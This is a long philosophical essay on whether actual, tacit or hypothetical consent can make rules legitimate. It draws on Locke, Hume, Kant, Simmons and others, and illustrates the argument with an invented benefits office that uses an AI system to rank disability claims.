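# Actual and Hypothetical Consent as Sources of Legitimacy for Rules on Powerful Technologies

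## What do consent, legitimacy and fairness each mean?

Consent is one of the oldest answers in political philosophy to what gives some people the right to make rules for others. In its simplest form, a rule binds a person because she agreed to it, much as a promise binds whoever made it. Actual consent is agreement a person has given, while hypothetical consent is agreement she has not given but would give under stated conditions. John Locke, in late seventeenth-century England, required actual consent. A century later, Immanuel Kant required only that a whole people could agree to a law, and in the twentieth century the American philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Philosophers still dispute whether a rule can rightly bind people who never accepted it, and whether acceptance makes a rule fair. Both disputes now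 extend to the rules inside AI systems, which apply to many people who never had the chance to accept or refuse them.

### A refused claim

Suppose a public benefits office has more claims for disability support than it can pay. It buys an AI system that ranks the claims, and it pays from the top of the list until the quarter's budget runs out. The vendor's staff wrote the ranking rules, which add points for a doctor's letter and subtract points for a gap in the work record or a missed appointment. One claimant ranks too low to be paid, so the office refuses her claim and asks her to return two months of interim payments. Nobody had told her about the ranking, and she had not agreed to any of this.

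The case is invented, but its elements are realistic. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) lists the triage of claims among the ways AI systems "already govern". It cites a 2020 report that surveyed AI use across 142 US federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies and included the Social Security Administration among its case studies.

Someone who thinks the office has wronged her could have any of four questions in mind:

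- Did she agree to the rule?
- Had anyone the right to impose it on her? (This is the question of legitimacy, the right to make and apply rules for others.)
- Must she comply, for instance by repaying the money? (This is the question of political obligation, a moral duty to obey a rule because a legitimate authority made it.)
- Is the rule fair?

These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. Even if she never agreed to the rule, someone might still have the right to impose it. A surgeon needs each patient's agreement, but a city does not ask each driver before changing its traffic rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent* observes that people do not generally think it should, even when the change affects accident rates on a large scale. Her agreement would not have shown that the rule was fair, either. If she had accepted, with full knowledge,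 a ranking that deducts points for surnames late in the alphabet, the deduction would still be arbitrary.

Legitimacy and fairness are also distinct, though philosophers disagree about how independent they are. A properly elected legislature can have every right to pass a mean-spirited eligibility rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, Rawls thought institutions could be legitimate but unjust. He also thought just institutions were always legitimate. Philip Pettit, a contemporary political theorist, thinks they can be illegitimate, because a state can impose a just order in an inappropriate way. A small example would be a perfectly fair ranking that reached the office in a software update without any official's approval.

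Whether legitimacy implies a duty to comply depends on what "legitimate" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) separates three meanings, and the demand for repayment shows how they differ. The office might have a mere liberty to rule, in which case it does no wrong by sending the demand and collecting the money, but she may have no duty to pay. It might have a power to impose duties, in which case the demand itself makes it her duty to pay. Or it might have a full right to rule, which includes the liberty and the power and adds a claim against her that she obey. An older version of the entry illustrates the mere liberty with an army that occupies a territory in a just war. The army may be justified in coercing the inhabitants, but they owe it no obedience and may even be justified in trying to escape.

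A person can also have a duty to do what a rule requires without having a duty to obey the rule. If the claimant forged a doctor's letter to gain points, she would do wrong even if the office had no authority, because forgery is deceit. Political obligation is a duty that comes from a rule's source rather than its content. Repayment is a better test of it than forgery, because she may have no reason to return the money except that the office says she must.

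### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Actual consent can be express or tacit. A person gives express consent by an explicit act, such as making a statement, signing a document or raising a hand in a vote. She gives tacit consent by conduct or silence in a setting where these count as agreeing. The usual example is a board meeting where the chair proposes a date for the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The members have then tacitly consented to the date. This is still actual consent, because it is something the members did at a particular moment. For their silence to count as consent, they must be aware of the question, understand that silence will be taken as a yes, and be able to object without serious consequences for themselves.

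The claimant gave neither sort of consent. Although applying for support is conduct, no one had told her that applying would count as accepting a ranking.

Hypothetical consent is a claim about what someone would have agreed to, and involves no actual act of consent. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, warns against two ways of confusing it with actual consent. The first is to mistake hypothetical circumstances for hypothetical consent. Someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport if the friend's car is still at the garage has actually consented, even though the situation may never arise. The second is to confuse hypothetical consent with tacit consent, a mistake Stark finds the philosopher Colin McGinn making in a book review. The medical phrase "presumed consent" invites this second confusion, because it can mean either that a patient presumably did agree,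 without saying so, or that she presumably would have agreed had she been able to decide. A doctor who operates on an unconscious stranger can appeal only to what the patient would have wanted.

In *Forms and conditions* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), the philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes three versions of hypothetical consent. Ideal consent is what fully rational people would accept. Counterfactual consent is what real people would or could have accepted if someone had pressed them for an answer. Dispositional consent is what a real person, such as an unconscious patient, would have accepted had she been able to answer. Simmons regards only the dispositional version as a genuine appeal to consent. He thinks the other two are arguments that an arrangement is good or acceptable, whatever anyone has consented to.

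All three could come up in a defence of the benefits office. Its director might argue that rational people would accept some ranking when money is short, or that this claimant would have said yes if a clerk had asked. The second argument, the dispositional version, fits her case badly because she was conscious and had a telephone, so a clerk could have asked her.

Her agreement is also distinct from other people's. The office signed a contract with the vendor, and her fellow citizens may have voted for the politicians who set the budget. Simmons treats appeals to other people's agreement as weak substitutes for personal consent, arguing that even a majority's authority over a person seems to depend on her having already agreed to majority rule.

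### What makes consent valid

Now suppose the office adds a line to its form, "I accept automated ranking of my claim", with a box beside it, and the claimant ticks the box. She has given express consent, or at least appears to have. Whether that consent is valid depends on conditions that bioethicists have worked out in most detail, because so much of medicine relies on them.

She must be competent to make the decision, and an office that deals with people who have dementia or acute mental illness cannot assume that she is. She must also have the relevant information, though she doesn't need to know everything about the system, just as a patient doesn't need the whole history of her disease. One legal standard in medicine requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent. By that standard, the office should surely tell her that she loses points if she misses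 an appointment. Bioethicists disagree about whether people must understand such information or only be told it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she must intend to consent, and that there are some things no one can consent to, such as becoming a slave.

Consent must also be free of coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents. A robber's demand for money is a clear example. The claimant's case is less clear if the office will not look at a form with an empty box, since she may have no real option to refuse.

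Philosophers have used medical examples to debate whether consent is voluntary when someone has no decent alternative. Suppose a poor man can get a drug that will save his life only by joining a risky trial. Some hold that his consent is not voluntary because he has no decent alternative. But a rich woman whose only hope is a drug with miserable side effects has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks her doctors act wrongly in giving it to her. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer propose that a lack of options spoils consent only when the offer itself unfairly took the options away. On their view, the poor man's lack of options does not spoil his consent, because the trial's investigators, unlike a highwayman, did not take his options away. Other writers are less sure, and think that having no choice makes consent somewhat less voluntary, whatever the cause.

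On the Miller and Wertheimer test, the ticked box may or may not be valid consent, depending on what the claimant is left with if no agreement is reached. If the law already entitles her to an assessment, an office that withholds one until she ticks the box is threatening to leave her worse off than she should be, and her consent looks coerced. If nobody owes her an assessment, the office has made her an offer, and her poverty alone may not void her acceptance. It is therefore hard to tell whether she agreed freely without first knowing what she was owed.

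### Legitimacy as a right and as a belief

Abiri uses "legitimacy" for a belief rather than a right. He means, as sociologists often do, that the people subject to some power widely believe its holders exercise it rightfully. This usage goes back to Max Weber, who wanted to explain why some political orders last. Weber thought people obey more steadily when they believe in an order than when they act from habit or self-interest. They may believe in it because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders or because they trust its legality.

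A survey can measure this kind of belief. If nine in ten claimants tell a pollster that the office is entitled to rank them by machine, the office can expect fewer appeals. But Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argues that their belief would not give the office that right. If belief conferred the right to rule, a state could enlarge its authority by indoctrination, or owe it to the stupidity of its subjects. Conversely, a state with every right to rule may lose its people's support because they have been deceived or overwhelmed by war.

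Some theorists hold views that fall between the two senses. Abiri credits his definition to the political theorist David Beetham, but in the passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beetham says that belief in a power's legitimacy is not enough. The power must be justifiable in terms of people's beliefs. The office could not meet that test with a favourable poll. It would have to show that its ranking fits what claimants already think about matters such as need and desert.

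The sociological question is still worth asking because, as Abiri argues, good performance does not guarantee acceptance. Social media greatly widened access to speech, yet many people came to resent the few firms that set its rules. But "public acceptance" is a clear enough name for what he is studying, and it leaves "legitimacy" free for the moral right.

### A good rule from a body without standing

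Suppose the vendor's rules pick out the neediest claimants more reliably than tired caseworkers did and cut the wait from months to days. These are strong reasons for having such a system, but in Simmons's view they do not show that anyone had the right to apply it to this claimant.

Simmons's argument rests on a distinction between justifying an institution and showing that it is legitimate. Justifying an institution means answering objections to it by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than having no such institution. The anarchist objects to the state by denying that any state could meet this standard. Legitimacy, in Simmons's sense, is an exclusive right, held against particular people, to impose duties on them, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not. A state may therefore be legitimate with respect to some of its subjects and not others. On this strong definition,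 a state is legitimate with respect to a person if and only if that person has a political obligation to obey it, because the state's right to compliance correlates with the person's duty to comply.

Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and useful, and may treat its willing customers very well, but this does not entitle it to enrol someone who never asked for its services and send her a bill. It could gain that right only through dealings with her of the kind that normally give one party a claim on another. Consent is the obvious candidate, but Simmons leaves room for others, such as a person's receipt of benefits from a just state.

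The comparison fits the vendor closely, since the claimant never dealt with it, and the accuracy of its rules plays the same role as the firm's efficiency. The office is a harder case because the claimant came to it for help and a statute presumably charges it with deciding claims. These facts may give the office some standing, but that standing might not extend to rules that an outside company wrote.

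On the version of the view that Simmons prefers, everyone has a moral reason not to undermine a justified state and usually some reason to support it. But these reasons apply to every just state, so they cannot explain why someone owes special obedience to one of them.

Simmons says that most contemporary philosophers don't separate justification from legitimacy as he does. Rawls and Thomas Nagel, for example, argue that if reasonable people would accept an arrangement, that makes it both justified and legitimate. Simmons traces this approach to Kant. Part of the disagreement may be verbal, because "legitimacy" can mean either a bare liberty to coerce or a right to be obeyed, and the liberty is much easier to derive from an institution's merits. The rest is about whether an institution's actual history with each person matters in its own right. Simmons thinks that it does, and that the single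 argument for justification and legitimacy leaves it out.

These questions are more pressing when a technology affects outsiders. The office and the vendor signed a contract, but the claimant did not. The claimant is part of what we can call the affected public, meaning everyone whose interests a system's rules significantly affect, including people who never use it. These people are often too numerous and scattered to ask individually, and if each had a veto, one refusal could stop a system that everyone else wanted.

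## When does actual consent bind, and can silence count as agreement?

### Locke's argument from natural freedom

Simmons takes his interest in a state's dealings with each particular person from Locke. Locke wrote the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) in reply to Robert Filmer, a royalist who derived the power of kings from Adam's authority over his children. Locke argued that adults are by nature under no one's command. They are free to act and to use their possessions as they see fit, and they are equal, because none has more jurisdiction than another. Locke thought they are still bound by a law of nature, made by God and discoverable by reason, which forbids them to harm each other's life, health, liberty or possessions. Anyone may enforce that law by punishing offenders.

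Life on these terms would go badly, because people are poor judges of their own quarrels. There would also be no settled law, no impartial judge and often no power strong enough to carry out a just sentence. These defects give everyone a reason to want a government, but Locke did not think they place anyone under its authority. He argued that if adults start out free and equal, only a person's own consent can subject her to political power. Her neighbours may form a political community without her, since that leaves her as free as before, but they may not make her join.

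Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, compares political authority with Locke's account of parental authority. Parents have authority over a child because it serves the child's interests, which the child cannot yet judge. An adult may also judge her interests badly, as many smokers do, but that does not put her back under a guardian. So even proof that she would be better off under a government would not give the government authority over her.

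Once people have united, however, Locke let the majority decide for everyone. He argued that a single body has to move one way, and that it moves where the greater force carries it. He also argued that a member who had to obey only the decisions she agreed with would have promised nothing. And if every decision needed everyone's agreement, he thought, illness, business and differences of opinion would dissolve the society almost as soon as it began.

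The comparison with a moving body is weak because it does not explain why greater numbers should matter morally as greater force matters physically. The other two arguments are better, but they show only that a society needs some way of deciding without unanimity. Locke partly concedes this when he allows the members to agree expressly on a number larger than a majority. The majority's authority over a dissenter comes from her earlier agreement to join the society, so a majority cannot make someone a member without her consent.

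In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) describes a problem for the classic consent theorists, who assumed that a government is legitimate either for all its citizens or for none. On that assumption, a single refusal would make the government illegitimate even for those who had accepted it. Letting the majority consent for everyone avoids this result, but it binds people to a government they never accepted, which the theory was meant to rule out. Simmons tentatively suggests that Locke meant the majority's choice of government to bind only the founders, who had all agreed to unite. Everyone born later would have to consent personally.

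Locke held that parents cannot make promises that bind their descendants. A father may attach conditions to the land he leaves his son, but he cannot give away the son's liberty. Locke also offered an explanation for why nobody remembers consenting. People consent one at a time, as they come of age, he wrote, so the event passes unnoticed and they conclude that they were born subjects.

### What express and tacit consent commit a person to

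Locke thought express consent was straightforward. Anyone who gives it becomes a full member of the society and can return to her natural liberty only if the government collapses or some public act ends her membership.

Tacit consent requires much less and commits a person to less. Locke thought that anyone who has possessions in a country or enjoys any part of its territory gives it, even by renting a room for a week or travelling on the highway. In effect, being inside the borders is enough. She must obey the laws for as long as she owns property or stays there, but she can sell her land and leave. Living quietly under a country's laws, even for her whole life, does not make her a member of its society. Locke compared such a person to a guest who stays with a family and has to follow the rules of the house.

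It is odd that, for Locke, someone who swears allegiance can never withdraw it, while someone who has lived and prospered in the same country for decades may leave whenever she likes. Dietrich finds no persuasive argument in Locke against conditional express consent, such as consent with a right to resign. Stranger still, if only an express promise makes someone a member, most people born in a country have the same standing as resident foreigners, because they never make one. However, Locke also suggests that a son joins his father's society when he takes over the family land.

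Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, offers a way around this. He reads Locke as a lawyer might, and takes express consent to arise chiefly when a person seeks to vote. Tacit consent is then a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that someone has actually consented. On this reading, many more native-born people would count as members, and tacit consent would be evidence of agreement rather than a kind of agreement. But such a presumption is fair only if people have a practical way to rebut it.

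### What consent cannot authorise

Locke thought that a government's power was limited even after people had accepted it. It must rule by standing laws that people can know in advance, and the same laws must apply to rich and poor. It cannot take property without consent. A legislature also cannot give its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people authorised it to make laws, not to appoint other lawmakers. That last limit would count against a legislature that let a software vendor decide who deserves disability support, though perhaps not against one that set the criteria itself and bought a tool to apply them.

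One of Locke's arguments for these limits is that nobody can transfer a power she lacks. Nobody has arbitrary power over her own life or anyone else's, so a legislature, which holds only the power people gave it, cannot have such power either. The argument depends on Locke's belief that people are God's property and may not destroy themselves, so someone who thinks her life is her own has less reason to accept it.

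Locke's other argument is that we cannot suppose anyone meant to agree to an absolute ruler, because no rational creature changes her condition in order to make it worse. Under a ruler who commands 100,000 men, she would be worse off than if she faced the same men singly in a state of nature. Locke uses the example of an army to show how the purpose of a power limits it. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but not to hand over a penny, because the soldier's money has nothing to do with the purpose of military command.

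Simmons thinks limits of this kind fit poorly with a theory of consent. Consent theorists insist that no one may decide what is in another person's interest, but a theorist who sets these limits overrules a person's choice because it is bad for her. He asks why someone should not sell her right of self-defence for $100 to a friend who she knows would never harm her.

The objection is stronger against some uses of Locke's argument than others. Tacit consent has no written terms, so someone has to work out what it covers, and they can reasonably assume that people did not agree to their own ruin. That assumption is much harder to make about a person who has knowingly signed away her protection. In her case, Locke has to claim that she had no such power to give, or rely on some other account of rights that does not depend on her choices.

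Locke says a government may tax people only with their own consent, but he counts the consent of a majority, or of its representatives, as each taxpayer's own. That is plausible only if the taxpayer has already agreed to be represented in this way, so the argument still depends on whether she ever consented to join the political community.

### Hume's reply

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), conceded that the earliest societies must have begun by consent, because people are too close in strength for one person to subdue many without help. But he thought an agreement that old could have no authority now, especially since its defenders denied that fathers could bind their children.

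Hume also argued that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. He made no exception for the English Revolution of 1688, which brought William III to the throne, although Locke had written in his preface that he hoped to establish William's title in the consent of the people. By Hume's count, a majority of seven hundred men decided for nearly ten million. Most of the ten million may have been glad of the decision, but they had no say in it, and anyone who refused to submit could be punished.

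Locke could accept much of this history. He held that conquest creates no right to rule, and he thought arguments from what has been to what ought to be had little force. He could reply that if most states began in violence, they need some later act of consent to be legitimate. Hume's remarks on tacit consent are therefore more damaging, because a Lockean would look to tacit consent for that later act.

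Hume argued that people can consent tacitly only when they believe they have a choice. Most people, he thought, believe they owe allegiance by birth, so it is absurd to treat staying in their country as a choice. Many also have no free choice to leave, such as poor peasants or artisans who know no foreign language and live from day to day on small wages. Hume compared this to saying that a man consents to the authority of a ship's master by staying on board, though others carried him on while he slept and he would drown if he jumped off.

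A less famous example in the essay is just as good. Suppose a usurper drives out a king and rules for a dozen years over people who hate him but dare not rebel. Then the king returns, and the people are overjoyed. They lived quietly in the country under both men. If residence is consent, they consented to both, so consent cannot explain why only the king had a right to rule.

Hume thought consent could justify government and called it "the best and most sacred" foundation, but he thought it so rare that there had to be another. He proposed usefulness, because society cannot survive without magistrates, and magistrates cannot do their work unless people obey them. Usefulness also explains why we should keep our promises, since trade and cooperation would fail if nobody did. Hume concluded that we gain nothing by deriving the duty to obey from the duty to keep promises, since both rest on usefulness.

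Promising and allegiance are less alike than Hume suggests. Perhaps the practice of promising owes its authority to its usefulness, but it binds a person only after she has made a promise. Hume wants allegiance to bind people who have made no such commitment, and the usefulness of promises cannot show that it does. Dietrich objects that an interest in having a government may give someone a reason to take on an obligation, but does not itself put her under one. It is also unclear which government she should obey, since several might be able to keep order. Hume admitted that this is often uncertain, and gave considerable weight to whoever already holds power. That is a sensible rule for avoiding civil war, but it gives the heirs of a conqueror the same claim as the heirs of a founder whom everyone had accepted.

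### When silence counts

The board meeting described earlier, whose chair proposes a date and hears no objection, is Simmons's example. He used it to work out exactly what the members' silence needs if it is to bind them. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of the 1976 article where he did so, the main purpose of a promise is to take on an obligation, while the main purpose of consent is to authorise what someone else does. IAPSS's *Tacit consent individual will and political obligation*, an essay from a political science students' association, quotes part of his list of conditions. In outline, the whole list is:

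- The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows it.
- There is a definite period of reasonable length for objections, and she knows how to make one.
- It is clear when the period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting will not do her extreme harm.

Silence does not count as consent when one of these conditions is missing. A member who has dozed off, or who thinks the discussion is still open, has not chosen to stay silent. If the chair announces that anyone who objects must resign, the members' silence shows only that they want to keep their jobs.

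Residence fails nearly all of these conditions. Most states never tell young adults that staying will count as acceptance. They set no period for objecting, so it is unclear when silence would become binding. The only way to object is to emigrate, which is usually hard and may mean losing one's work, language and family. Simmons adds that counting residence as consent would make every government legitimate. Locke needed a sign of consent that every citizen of a good state could have given, but citizens of bad states give the same sign by living there.

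In *Consent by Residence*, Puryear (2019) thinks philosophers have dismissed residence too quickly as a form of consent. He describes a port terminal in Barbados with a sign saying that anyone who enters consents to a search. He read the sign and went in because he wanted to see the city. He did not aim to consent, or to communicate consent, but he could hardly have complained if the guards had searched him. Puryear also thinks people can consent without knowing it, provided they should have known, as a diner should know that he will have to pay for the meal he orders. A person may stay somewhere voluntarily even if she could not have left, provided that free action does not require the ability to do otherwise.

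The example does show that people can consent without making consent their aim. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* reports that Raz, a legal philosopher, made the same point about visitors to a park with posted rules. But the terminal has a sign, and a traveller who dislikes it can turn around, while residents have no comparable notice or way to refuse. Raz's definition also requires people to believe that their behaviour changes what others may do, and few residents believe this about continuing to live where they do.

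In another of Puryear's examples, staying seems to count as consent because a host has announced that any guest who stays past ten o'clock agrees to share the cost of cleaning. The host can set this condition because the house is his, and the guests could ignore a neighbour who came in and made the same announcement. Likewise, a state can make residence count as consent by declaring it so only if it already has the right to set terms for everyone in its territory, which is what the consent was supposed to establish.

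**Voting** looks more promising because it is something people do, but a ballot only lets them choose which candidate or party should govern, not whether any of them should have authority. A person may vote for the less harmful of two parties while rejecting the whole system. She can't refuse by staying at home either, since the winners will govern her anyway. If the authorities treat voters and non-voters alike, neither voting nor abstaining shows who has consented. Davis's proposal that people consent when they seek to vote avoids some of these problems, because people who register are applying for a status. It would still need a general understanding that those who register accept a duty to obey, and it would leave out everyone who never registers.

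**Accepting benefits** is what Locke had in mind when he wrote of the traveller on the highway. Nobody can decline the protection of an army or the cleaner air that follows from a pollution law, so receiving these benefits does not show consent. A person who seeks a benefit, such as a passport, may well accept the rules printed on the application form, but she does not thereby accept every law of the state. The same limit applies to people who click through online terms of service. Simmons's conditions allow that someone who takes benefits may owe something in return, but that would be a duty of fairness or gratitude, and it would hold whether or not she had agreed to anything.

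Some people do meet the conditions for binding consent. Klosko, in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, names naturalised citizens as the clearest examples, perhaps along with officials and soldiers who swear an oath. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who learns about a country's laws before settling there. These groups are small in most countries.

### If almost nobody has consented

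Dietrich accepts most of what Hume says about existing states but denies that it refutes Locke. Hume's history shows that few governments, if any, meet Locke's standard for most of their citizens. This would have disappointed Locke, who hoped to vindicate governments that protect people's rights, but wanting an easier standard is not an argument for one. Locke required consent because he held that free and equal adults have no natural superior, and Hume's history does not challenge that claim.

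To meet the standard, Dietrich says, a state would have to either ask its citizens formally whether they accept membership or tell them that it will treat continued residence as acceptance. It would also have to let them emigrate, let groups secede and form their own states, and either tolerate an anarchist society on its territory or set aside land for one. In Dietrich's view, anyone who stayed under these conditions would have consented, even if she disliked every option. Dietrich imagines a socialist whose only alternatives are to emigrate, live without a state, or join a breakaway republic of vegans. If the socialist stays, Dietrich argues, he cannot complain that there is no socialist state to join, because he has no right to make others build one with him.

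This only partly answers Hume. Emigrants need another state to admit them, and a seceding region will usually contain people who want to stay. The peasant still cannot afford to travel. Dietrich acknowledges most of these difficulties, but mentions only in a footnote that material circumstances may affect whether an option is really available. If they do, a state might have to redistribute a good deal of wealth before the poor could consent to its rule. Other critics think the whole approach is mistaken. *Tacit Consent Without Political Obligation* argues that tacit consent is an indefensible basis for political obligation, not just one that applies to few people.

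Someone who keeps Locke's standard and accepts Hume's facts arrives at what Simmons calls philosophical anarchism, the view that most people have no duty to obey the law just because it is the law. Unlike political anarchism, it does not call for abolishing the state, which may be far better than anything that would replace it. Robert Paul Wolff thought no state could be legitimate, but Simmons and Dietrich think one could be if it obtained the right consent.

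In daily life the conclusion changes less than one might expect, because murder and theft remain wrong whoever forbids them. But it causes difficulty with the many laws that require things that would not otherwise be duties, such as paying tax at a certain rate or returning an overpayment by a certain date. A philosophical anarchist has to look for a reason to obey each of them. The benefits claimant from the previous section could ask whether other people need the money more than she does, or whether she received it through an honest mistake. A lawful office's demand for the money would not settle whether she should repay it, even if the office had followed a fair procedure.

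This also brings back a problem that Locke wanted government to solve. He thought people should leave the state of nature because they judge their own cases with too much passion and too little knowledge. If no law has authority over someone who has not consented, she must decide for herself which laws she should obey, including those that cost her money. She might sensibly defer to officials who know more than she does, but she would be choosing to defer and could stop when she thought they were wrong.

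The position also conflicts with most people's belief that the laws of a decent democracy bind those who live under it in a way that a dictator's decrees do not. Simmons can say that the democracy is more justified and deserves more support, but not that it has a greater right to be obeyed by people who never accepted it. Hume regarded a conflict with common opinion as decisive evidence against a moral theory. That seems too strong, since common opinion once favoured the divine right of kings, but the conflict is a reason to check whether Locke's standard was right.

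### Did Locke require actual consent?

Some scholars doubt that Locke made political obligation depend on something each person does, as the argument so far has assumed. The American political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *Obligation and Consent* (1965–66) that his theory is about hypothetical consent. On her reading, people's obligation to obey depends on the character of their government, in particular whether it keeps within the terms that rational people would have set. That would explain why Locke accepted signs of consent as flimsy as walking on a road. It also fits his habit of arguing from what we can suppose a rational creature to have agreed to.

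But those passages are mostly about the limits of a government's power. Locke says repeatedly that a person comes under that power only by her own consent. His contrast between governments and parents also supports the ordinary reading. If it were enough that rational people would accept a government, he would not have needed to distinguish so sharply between ruling adults and caring for children. Locke seems to have thought that reasonable terms determine what people consent to, but that a person has consented only if she has actually done something to give her consent.

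Layman (2016), in *Two Concepts of Consent in Locke's Political Theory*, rejects Pitkin's reading but agrees that, on the usual account, Locke's standard is either so strict that almost nobody has consented or so loose that the consent is too weak to bind anyone. Layman finds a second kind of consent in Locke's text, which he calls participatory. Elective consent is a separate act that comes before the thing consented to, as when a patient agrees to an operation, while participatory consent is part of the activity itself. In Hume's example, two men row a boat together without having promised to, and Layman thinks their rowing is consensual because of how they do it. In politics, people would consent by taking part, as equals, in a system that represents them and answers to them. This consent is meant to protect them from arbitrary power, and it does not require that they had a choice about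 joining.

Layman's main evidence is a passage on conquest in section 192, where Locke says that a conquered people cannot owe obedience until they are free to choose their government, or at least until they have secure property and laws to which they or their representatives have freely consented. Layman takes this to mean that representation and property are enough, even if the people never had the option of refusing. But Locke says only that these things must be in place before we can suppose that a people has consented, which leaves open whether more is required.

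Layman acknowledges that Locke allowed hereditary monarchy, which gives most subjects little part in making law, although Locke's insistence on consent to taxation would restrain any monarch who needed money. He also concedes that it is hard to explain how a single public will could represent each individual. Locke also thought that resident foreigners are bound in conscience to obey a country's laws, even if they live there all their lives without becoming members. Participatory consent cannot explain this obligation, because they have no share in making those laws, so Locke had to fall back on the tacit consent that Hume attacked.

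## What did Kant mean by a contract that no one signed?

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant describes an "original contract" by which a people unites under common laws, but he denies that it ever took place. If the contract had to be a real event, he argues, nobody could regard herself as bound by her constitution until we had proved from history that some nation had made the contract and left a record of it.

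Kant calls the contract an idea of reason, meaning a standard that people work out by reasoning and use to judge real laws, even though no such agreement ever took place. Its main use is to bind legislators, who must make only laws that could have come from the united will of a whole people and must regard each subject who can claim citizenship as if he had agreed. A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. If they could agree, everyone has a duty to regard the law as just, even if the people would probably refuse it if asked now.

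This standard is possible consent, which is weaker than hypothetical consent. Kant's legislator has to show only that people could agree to a law, while Rawls later tried to show what they would agree to.

In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), his main work on law and politics, Kant starts from the will of a whole people because someone who decides for another person can always wrong him, but no one can wrong himself by what he decides for himself. So if everyone decides the same thing for everyone, the resulting law can wrong no one. Kant adds that the original contract is, strictly speaking, only the idea of the act by which a people forms itself into a state. In that act, people give up their lawless freedom entirely and immediately regain their freedom under laws that come from their own will. The 1793 essay offers a test for particular laws, while this part of the later book deals more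 with who may make law at all.

People plausibly cannot wrong themselves by what they actually decide, but it is much less plausible that nobody can wrong them by doing what they could have agreed to. A farmer could have sold his horse to a neighbour, but the neighbour still wrongs him by taking it. Kant therefore needs another reason to think that possible agreement is enough.

### Nobles, taxes and a permanent church

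Kant's example of a law that fails the test is one that makes some subjects a hereditary ruling class. He argues that being born is not something a child does, so it cannot give one subject a higher legal position than another. Every subject must be able to reach any rank that talent, hard work and luck can bring them, and others may not use inherited privileges to block them. But Kant allows people to inherit property, even if this makes some families much richer than others after several generations.

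Kant says that a people could not agree to a nobility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* suggests that he means rational agreement. It would be irrational for those outside the privileged class to accept fewer rights than those inside it, and no further information about the world could change that. Kant cannot mean that such agreement is psychologically impossible, since many peoples lived under a nobility for centuries and some were proud of it.

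Kant's other main example is a war tax. Suppose a government taxes all its subjects in proportion to their means, and many of them think the war is unnecessary. Kant says they cannot call the tax unjust on that ground, because the war may be unavoidable and the tax indispensable. The government may know of a threat that its subjects do not. But if it taxes some estate owners heavily and exempts others of the same class, a whole people could never agree to the law. The subjects may then protest, because an unequal distribution of burdens cannot be just.

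A third example is a law that declares certain religious doctrines and forms of worship permanently valid. Kant thinks a people has no right to make such a law for itself, because doing so would prevent its descendants from correcting old mistakes or advancing their understanding.

These examples show how much the test differs from a vote. The evenly levied tax passes even if most people would vote against it, and the permanent church fails even if every living person wants it. The test is therefore sometimes harder to pass than actual consent, because legislators have to consider people who are not yet born and cannot rely on an agreement in which people give up their own standing. Kant also argues that nobody can contract to have only duties and no rights, because she would give up the right to make contracts and so invalidate the contract itself. This is a better reason for limiting consent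 than Locke's claim that people belong to God, but it rules out only a complete surrender of rights, not the sale of a single right such as self-defence.

### How much the test leaves undecided

The test excludes some laws but does not determine which of the others to adopt. A tax of 10 per cent, a tax of 20 per cent and no tax at all can all pass. Kant accepted this. He thought a legislator could misjudge whether a measure was prudent, but not whether it was consistent with right, by which he meant the limits on each person's freedom that let everyone else be free under a general law. He refused to base laws on happiness because people disagree about what it is. A ruler who tries to make his subjects happy according to his own idea of happiness treats them as children, and Kant thought such a government the worst despotism he could conceive of.

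Even within these limits, the test is less exact than Kant implies. Suppose the war tax exempts landowners whose fields the enemy has burned. A whole people could surely agree to that, although the burden is unequal. So an exemption fails the test only if there is no good enough reason for it, and someone has to judge whether there is.

Kant also leaves unclear how much a legislator may assume about the facts. If it is enough that a war might be necessary, a king could justify almost any evenly distributed burden by imagining a suitable emergency. A stricter test would require some evidence, but Kant does not say how much.

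The same difficulties would arise at the benefits office. People could agree to a rule that ranks claims when money is short, but hardly to one that deducts points for surnames late in the alphabet. Yet the office could not use the test to decide how many points to deduct for a missed appointment, or whether to count a gap in someone's work record against her at all.

### Why the duty to live under law comes first

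Kant thought that people who cannot avoid affecting one another have a duty to live under common laws, whether or not they have consented. Locke, by contrast, thought that adults are free of political authority until they consent to it. Kant based this duty on each person's equal right to freedom, whereas Hobbes and Locke argued from the benefits of having a government.

Without a state, each person has to act on her own judgment of what is right. Suppose two honest neighbours both claim the same field. If one fences it, he alone decides to put everyone else under a duty to stay off. Nobody else has agreed to his authority, and he would not accept theirs if they tore down the fence. Kant concludes that only a common will, with the power to enforce its decisions, can settle such claims without subjecting one person to another's private choice. *Leaving the State of Nature*, by Helga Varden,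 attributes to the early modern contract theorists in general the related view that only a public authority can achieve justice as freedom and equality for all.

On this view, someone who refuses to join leaves her neighbours less free than before, because she still lives beside them while claiming to be the judge of their rights as well as her own. Kant therefore held, against Locke, that her neighbours could make her join. *The Postulate of Public Right*, a short guide to the *Doctrine of Right*, stresses that Kant treats the need to enter a lawful state as a postulate of practical reason, and so not as optional.

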